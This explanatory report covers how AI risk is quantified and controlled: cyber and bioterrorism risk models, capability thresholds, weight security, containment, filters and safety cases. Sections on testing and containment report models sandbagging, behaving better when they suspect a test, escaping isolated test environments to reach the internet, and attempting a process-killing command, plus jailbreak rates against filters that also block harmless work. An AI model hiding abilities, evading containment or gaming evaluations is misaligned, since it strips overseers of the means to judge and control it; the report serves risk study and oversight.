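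Human experts and a language model both estimated the risk in the small-company scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

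The researchers estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks would increase it further. In some scenarios the loss rose mostly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others because it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation, that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, is possible, but the decrease was partly an artefact of the model's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. In the hospital example, a long tail of expensive outcomes made the average twice the median, so cutting off that tail would lower the average even if nothing else changed.

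The largest estimated increase from the AI of the time was in amateur phishing. AI plausibly helps amateurs write convincing emails, but neither benchmark tests this, and the estimate came from a language model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge these problems and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so adding up their estimates would understate the total.

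### Biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the chance that one person or a very small group, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, would release an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The model has six parts: how many people have each level of scientific training, how many of them could make a virus, how many of those would be stopped, how many would try, how likely a release is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

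Righetti then asked what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. In a controlled trial, it would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also have to help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts judged satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

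| Estimate (90% range in brackets) | Without such AI | With it, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

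Righetti estimates 12,000 additional deaths per year, or roughly $100 billion in harm at the value American agencies put on a life. OpenAI's framework uses the same amount to define severe harm. If AI also helped people discover more dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to about 50,000 deaths per year.

In the model, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. Breaking the risk into parts revealed this difference, which a capability score could not show.

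The ranges are too wide to show whether a model meets a limit. For example, a limit of a 1% yearly chance of such an epidemic would fall inside both of Righetti's ranges, with and without AI. The relative increase is less uncertain, because many of the unknowns, such as how many people would attempt an attack, affect both ranges. The reviewers also estimated a roughly sixfold rise, but they had read Righetti's analysis first, so their estimate is not independent confirmation.

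The death figures are medians of the simulations. Weighing costs against benefits requires the average, which would probably be several times higher because the ranges are so lopsided.

More recent work has extended the method without yet producing much better data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's six steps to biological risk to compare the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It uses one scenario for all three companies, in which a novice with a basic scientific education attacks civilians with a known agent. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) explained that figures for such a scenario are hard to get because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. These problems make it difficult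 to establish how much a novice could do without AI, let alone with it.

### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by asking assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card for the AI system.

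To use invented figures, an assessor might decide that the yearly chance of some accident is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and that the damage would be between $100 million and $1 billion. Giving bands like these is more honest than claiming a probability of 0.37%. But the uncertainties still multiply, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million a year. Bands can distinguish a trivial risk from an enormous one, but they can't show whether a model is just under a limit or just over it.

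Engineers can estimate the risk from a system by combining the known failure rates of its parts. Bands don't make this method usable for AI models because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, nobody can divide a neural network into such parts. An AI system might also fail in new ways, which is a particular problem for loss of control. None of the studies above gives a number for that risk.

### Why some researchers distrust the numbers

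*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest general case against such estimates. They consider three ways of getting a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but AI has never wiped out humanity or done anything close enough to stand in for that. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as physicists do for asteroid strikes, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they regard as guesswork that looks more rigorous once it has a number attached. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such guesses, because it could not justify the restrictions to citizens who disagree.

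A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of rare disasters accurately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of the same result if 1% were correct, so the forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 100 and still have a record that looks good.

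The essay is about human extinction, and its argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where there are many past cases to count. Righetti's subject falls between the two, because nobody has ever caused an epidemic by terrorism, but there are records of smaller biological attacks and of natural epidemics. Righetti cites the essay for the milder recommendation that forecasters should explain clearly how they reached their numbers.

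Experts disagree widely about rare attacks. Righetti notes that two researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. In SaferAI's study, experts whose estimates were far from the rest of the group should have given wider ranges if they took the disagreement seriously. Some did, but others hardly did. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do three times worse than the baseline figure, apparently because the expert had overlooked it.

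Dependence between the inputs can also change the result a lot. The simulation of the hospital attacks assumed that the three inputs were independent. But if AI were more useful than expected, there might be more attacks, more successes and larger losses together. If the three inputs moved perfectly together, the 90% range would widen from $10–540 million to $3 million–$1.9 billion, and the average would rise from $155 million to about $510 million, while the median would stay at $75 million.

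According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every connection would be a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. SaferAI deals with part of the problem by making each attack step conditional on the previous one, tying the steps to the AI model's benchmark results, and taking all the inputs for any one simulation run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's figures stay together.

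Attackers also adapt. If a hospital improves its email filters, criminals may telephone its staff instead. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both lock and steal victims' files but increasingly only steals them. Defenders change their methods too, so a model of one typical attack goes out of date and has to be replaced repeatedly.

Adding more detail could make a risk model worse. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants warned that a detailed model with poor data can seem more accurate than it is, because its results depend on many poorly supported assumptions. A simpler model that is right to within a factor of ten may be more useful.

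### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of quantification reply that WASH-1400, the nuclear reactor safety study, also had hardly any accidents to count. SaferAI's models break a cyberattack into parts, much as that study did with a meltdown.

The comparison with nuclear power holds for the structure of the estimate but not for the data. Nuclear engineers had failure records for the small steps, while analysts of AI risk often have to ask experts about those too. Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, and many victims keep quiet about successful ones. Past data is also a weaker guide to future attacks, because attackers may have a much better AI model next year, while a pump will fail at about the same rate. WASH-1400 had better data and was still overconfident in its reviewers' view, so the comparison is partly a reason to be cautious about AI risk estimates.

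Researchers could close some of this gap by measuring the small steps directly. In an uplift study, they give some people access to an AI model, give others only ordinary tools, and compare how well the two groups do. This replaces an expert's guess with a measured result. But uplift studies are expensive, they cover only AI models that already exist, and researchers can't run them on a state's spies. Researchers can extend estimates based on benchmarks to models that don't exist yet, though this requires even more guesswork.

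A better argument for numbers is that they reveal disagreements that words hide. Two experts can both say that a model gives criminals "meaningful uplift" when one means a 33% chance of success and the other means 60%. Once they write down their figures, they can find out why they differ, as happened in the malware workshop.

Inaccurate estimates can also help a company choose between safeguards. Two risk models might give estimates of yearly loss that differ by a factor of ten, yet both show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as a good sign and favour running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If every model produces the same ranking of safeguards, the company has a good reason to start with the top one. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if all the models relied on the same experts or benchmarks.

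This defence doesn't cover Campos and colleagues' proposal to check a model against a fixed limit. That check requires an estimate of the absolute level of risk, which is less trustworthy than the relative estimates.

### Can anyone check a risk model?

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a model of flood damage against decades of floods. The workshop participants could not find an equivalent test for catastrophic AI risk, because such catastrophes have not happened and nobody has kept good records of near misses. They left open what standard of proof would be both achievable and sufficient. Jackson and colleagues include several people who build risk models, among them Murray and Wisakanto, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

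Risk models are hard to test even for cyberattacks, which happen all the time. Different sources give very different figures for the damage, and incident reports rarely record whether the attackers used AI. Comparisons with a world without AI are also getting harder, because as criminals adopt AI in ways that investigators can't see, analysts will have fewer attacks they can safely treat as unassisted.

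The participants suggested partial checks. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attackers barely affects the result, an error in that number can't matter much. An analyst can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the figures. These checks show whether a risk model is fragile, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. Uplift studies do test a model against the real world, but only for single steps.

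Language models used as experts are cheap enough to supply thousands of estimates, but an AI company that relied on them would be using AI to judge how dangerous AI is. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could give biased estimates, perhaps strategically, and that nobody would notice without real outcomes to compare the estimates with. They want human experts to supervise the process. The participants also disagreed about how well human superforecasters could replace specialists on highly technical questions.

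The participants also disagreed on how often to update a risk model. Most preferred to update it after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than on fixed dates. For this to work, analysts would have to record the assumption behind every input so that they could tell which assumptions no longer hold after a change.

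How much validation a risk model needs also depends on its purpose. A rough model may be adequate for choosing between safeguards. But to show that an AI system stays below a risk limit, a developer would need a trustworthy upper bound on the system's total risk. The participants noted that many current methods provide something closer to a lower bound, because each risk model covers only the scenarios somebody chose to include.

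## How is a risk limit turned into tests a model must pass?

A developer that sets a limit of, say, a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage has to translate it into things its staff can measure, because no test directly gives a yearly probability of disaster. Campos and colleagues use key risk indicators (KRIs) to measure the level of risk, such as the share of hacking puzzles a model solves, and key control indicators (KCIs) to measure the strength of the safeguards, such as how often testers get past a model's refusals.

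An if-then rule requires the control indicator to reach its threshold if the risk indicator reaches its own. Campos and colleagues illustrate this with Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles from the malware workshop. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% per year.

The example is fictional. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 60% poses that much risk or that level 3 security would bring the risk under the limit. The security levels also describe only how hard a model is to steal. A real developer would need at least one more control threshold, to address criminals who open an ordinary account and trick the model into helping.

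For misuse, that threshold might limit the number of conversations per month in which users get around the safeguards. Campos and colleagues also want indicators for assurance processes, which are ways of giving positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm. One such indicator could be the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer. These indicators are still largely placeholders, since in early 2025 no assurance process could give strong guarantees about a large language model.

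A good risk indicator needs a known connection to harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to manage to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would indicate real-world risk. The malware workshop instead started with existing puzzles and asked experts what they implied about risk, and the experts disagreed.

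### Any two of the numbers fix the third

Suppose a model without safeguards would carry an 8% yearly risk of a disaster, and the limit is 1%. If the safeguards fail a fraction *f* of the time, the developer needs:

8% × f ≤ 1%, so f ≤ 12.5%

If the next model would carry a 20% risk without safeguards, they may fail at most 5% of the time. In general:

remaining risk = risk without safeguards × failure rate

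The risk indicator stands in for the first number on the right, and the control indicator stands in for the second. Choosing any two of the three numbers determines the third.

| Yearly risk without safeguards | How often the safeguards fail | Yearly risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

In the third row, a developer whose safeguards fail 10% of the time and can't be improved can only build models that would carry at most a 10% risk without them. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks. Developers mostly have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities instead. In the last row, a developer that has built a more capable model and kept the old safeguards has accepted a 2.5% risk, even if it never stated that figure.

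All this assumes risk is proportional to the failure rate, so that safeguards which stop three quarters of attacks remove three quarters of the risk. This assumption is often wrong because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts and a criminal makes 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The filter could let through only about one attempt in 2,000 if this criminal's overall chance of success is to be kept at 5%. A control indicator should therefore measure how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds. The attackers who get through are also likely to be the most skilled, so 5% of attackers could cause much more than 5% of the harm.

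The risk without safeguards is also hard to estimate. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, a narrow range compared with those in the previous section, the permitted failure rate could be anywhere from 50% down to 3.3%. A cautious developer would have to design for 3.3%.

### Measuring what a model can do

A developer needs to know the most that a model can do, since attackers will look for that. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, by giving it better tools, more computing time or several attempts at each task. A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, and a hacker can usually tell which attempt worked.

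Campos and colleagues want testers to put in as much effort as the likely attackers would. Testers can easily fall short of this. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its own policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

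Testers may also have to turn safeguards off, because a model that refuses to attack a system might still be capable of doing so. Turning them off makes the test itself hazardous. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's usual safeguards were down for testing during a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

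Models also improve between tests, so a developer needs a margin below the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and scores rise by up to eight points between tests, the developer should act at 52%. Anthropic's first policy required a margin large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it couldn't predict a model's future abilities with confidence using its techniques.

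How often a model should be tested depends on how fast it changes. Campos and colleagues propose testing at set increases in training compute and also at fixed time intervals, because better tools or prompts can make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The concern about quality is fair, but six months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

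Some behaviour appears only after testing is over. Anthropic put its Mythos Preview model through a 24-hour review before allowing wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged later, during monitored internal use. The long tasks that worried Anthropic most were hard to test in that time.

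A model can become riskier without changing, for example if criminals start using language models more or somebody builds a better hacking tool around one. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track indicators from outside the laboratory too, including real incidents. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* reported that Anthropic had raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models. The rating covers hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems.

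### OpenAI's Astra crosses a threshold

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It slowed the model down before it had a firm answer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

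In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Critical means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps.

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the kernel of an operating system (the core program that controls the machine), and built working exploits for them. Fried reported that the model had chained two unknown flaws together, and that OpenAI was disclosing both to the software's maintainers. This is much better evidence than a puzzle score, because the model couldn't have memorised unpublished flaws, and the tests used real software, so nobody has to guess whether the skill carries over. Deciding that the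 model could do the same to "many" systems still took judgement.

In response to the finding, OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI warned that these measures might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and acknowledged that the restrictions would hinder some defenders. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

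OpenAI's decision followed the if-then pattern, and its early warning in August worked as a safety margin. But the threshold, like those of most companies, does not specify a probability of harm, so nobody can use it to calculate how often Astra's safeguards are allowed to fail.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July and was still current in December, has four thresholds:

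- **Known types of chemical and biological weapons.** A model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results.
- **New types of chemical and biological weapons.** A model could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.
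- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** An organisation relies so heavily on AI systems, and gives them so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, plausibly because of automation.

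The doubling is a stricter condition than it may seem, because gains multiply from year to year. If better methods and more computing power together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, progress has doubled when one year brings two years' gain, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach that rate.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger could arrive between two tests, but it leaves outsiders with no test result to check.

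Anthropic's original policy made more detailed commitments than its current one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the original paired levels of capability with required safeguards, as Campos and colleagues recommend. In the current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead. This is honest about the state of the science, and an argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

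Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its framework had levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Several referred to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is closer to a risk limit than a description of what a model can do, but doesn't include a number.

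Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability like Astra's would not by itself cross any of its four thresholds. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the company still held its Claude Mythos model back from general release as too powerful. A developer can therefore be cautious without a threshold, but with one, outsiders know beforehand what should make the developer act and can complain if it doesn't.

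### Tests that become too easy

Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, its score can't rise further. Two models that both score 100% on Cybench could differ greatly in what they can do to a real network, and a 60% threshold wouldn't distinguish between them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. According to Shah, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both by May 2026. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. Models could still improve on those success rates, but the institute had no unsolved range left.

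Testing on real software, as OpenAI did with Astra, avoids this ceiling, but the results are harder to compare. Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw, the next model has to look for a different one, which may be easier or harder to find. Such tests also need scarce experts and produce working attacks that somebody has to keep secret.

### Models that hold back

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how well models recognise tests, describes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Suppose a developer must add the safeguards once a model solves 60% of the puzzles. A model that could solve 80% but deliberately solves only 50% would stay below that threshold, so the developer would not add them.

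OpenAI's positive finding about Astra doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because a working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, whatever the model was trying to do. But a model can hide an ability by sandbagging, so a finding that a model is below the threshold does depend on its cooperation. Such findings were becoming harder to make even without sandbagging. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

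### Models that suspect a test

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously reasoned about being in alignment evaluations, which are tests of how a model chooses to behave. This matters most for risks such as loss of control, where the developer needs to know what the model would do when nobody is testing it.

There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, though it won't necessarily do so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced such suspicions less. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers gave it a tempting opportunity, which suggests that its good behaviour in the ordinary tests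 had depended partly on recognising them.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safeguard could look more effective than it is. Suppose a model would carry a 20% yearly risk without safeguards, and its main safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. In tests it complies with 2% of these requests, so the remaining risk appears to be 0.4%. If it complies with 10% when it doesn't suspect a test, the remaining risk is actually 2%, twice the 1% limit.

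According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

This awareness is also difficult to measure. Testers usually look for it in the text a model writes while reasoning, which gives only a lower bound, since a model may detect that it is being tested without writing so. This text may also be becoming a less reliable sign. InfoQ notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from its own tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that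 allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. A model may also seem unaware by one measure and very aware by another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 openly available models and found that only one of 15 pairs was significantly correlated.

How often a model suspects it is being tested would be more informative if compared with how often it suspects this in real use. If it suspected a test almost as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would barely help it distinguish tests from real use, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The tests would be much less informative if the model hardly ever suspected one during ordinary work.

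When a developer can't show that a model is below an ability threshold, it can assume the model has crossed it, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August. At worst, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards. It can't take the same approach to a control indicator, because a developer that assumed its safeguards had failed could never release a capable model. Instead, it has to keep checking the safeguards in real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test but a failure can do real harm.

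## Which measures reduce the risk, and how well do they work?

A criminal group that wants to use an AI model against a hospital could steal the model, or it could open an ordinary account and try to get past the safeguards. The model might also do damage without a criminal's involvement, by breaking into a system its operators never meant it to access.

Campos and colleagues propose three kinds of measure. Containment measures control who can access a model and what the model can access. Deployment measures protect against misuse and accidents while a model is in use. Assurance processes are supposed to show that even a dangerously capable model is safe. AI companies now use many containment and deployment measures and publish some figures on how well they work, but assurance processes are still mostly at the planning stage.

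### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, so one theft cancels every deployment measure. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define five security levels by the strongest attack that a developer could probably stop:

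| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
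| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer worried about ransomware gangs would aim for level 3, and one worried about a foreign intelligence service would need level 4 or 5. The stronger measures that Campos and colleagues mention include storing the weights in extreme isolation and letting only approved programs run on the machines involved.

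The scale is useful because it makes a vague promise of "strong security" more specific. But the levels are based on expert judgement, since nobody can rehearse a state-backed attack by a thousand people. Campos and colleagues want outsiders to audit a developer's level before anyone relies on it. A company could also drop to a lower level without changing anything. If a hacking model lets ten people do the work of a hundred, a gang could mount a level 4 attack on a company with level 3 security.

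### Keeping the model in

Containment also has to stop the model from getting out. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. In the most drastic change, reported in October, OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company's protection changes as a model moves out of the laboratory. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details:

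| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff doing ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training, so it puts three barriers around the model. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

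If something goes wrong anyway, researchers need to be able to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts where the company's computers generate the output, so it works whether or not a researcher's program has a stop function. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had reached the internet. A person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to halt the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives staff who receive a top-priority alert 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity.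 If most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do, a faster switch would not have shortened it much.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports results including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. It is good that OpenAI found these holes. But people who knew what they were defending against had already strengthened the barriers, and a later model may find holes that today's models miss.

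Sometimes the barrier is missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a misconfiguration left models connected to the internet during a test. One occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Refusals, filters and checks on customers

Suppose the criminals open an account and ask a chatbot for help hacking into the hospital. The model's training should make it refuse. If it doesn't, a filter (usually another AI model, called a classifier) may block the request or the answer. The company may also reserve its strongest hacking features for customers it has checked. If these measures fail, investigators may later find the criminals through the usage records and close the account.

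The clearest before-and-after figures for filters are nearly two years old and come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested Anthropic's filters against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24% more computing power.

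Nearly all users are harmless, so even that low rate of false alarms would affect many of them. If a service handled a million conversations a day and 100 of them were malicious, filters with these error rates would stop about 96 of the 100 and also block about 3,800 harmless conversations. Roughly 39 of every 40 blocked conversations would be harmless, so the company couldn't ban users solely because the filter blocked a request.

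More recent results are less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the most serious kind of method for bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin because of the model's hacking skills, and expected its filters to keep blocking some harmless work.

Even if testers find no successful attacks, their results can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so 3,000 failed attacks would suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. But real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because they learn from each failure, and the best attackers may be more skilled than the testers.

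Verifying customers reduces the harm done when safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A hospital's security team can use Mythos to get help that Fable's safeguards would block. However, a dishonest employee of a verified organisation could still misuse Mythos.

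Investigators working afterwards can combine information from several accounts, which a filter judging one conversation can't do. OpenAI uses both AI agents and people for this. This works well against crimes that take weeks to prepare, but it doesn't help if the attacker needed only one answer.

Long-running agents create a similar difficulty, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the agent. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had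 permission to kill in its computing environment. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low severity rating seems partly due to luck.

### What goes into a safety case

Nobody can yet prove that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, so Campos and colleagues ask developers for a credible plan to create assurance processes, with the assumptions stated. These processes could include examining a model's inner workings to detect deception reliably. The closest thing companies have now is the safety case.

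A safety case starts with a main claim about a stated use, for instance that releasing a model to the public won't lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. The writers argue for this claim by dividing it into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence, such as test results. They should also list their assumptions, so that readers know what would overturn the case.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the usual arguments for AI. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try even if it could. (They add a fourth, for the future, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.)

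The September system card uses the first two arguments for different weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known one, so Anthropic had to rely on safeguards for known weapons. Developers will be able to use the first argument in fewer areas as models improve. OpenAI could no longer use it for hacking once it placed Astra over its Critical threshold.

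Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a long argument about loss of control, with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic also claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment, and that it has considered enough threats. The report also lists limitations and includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

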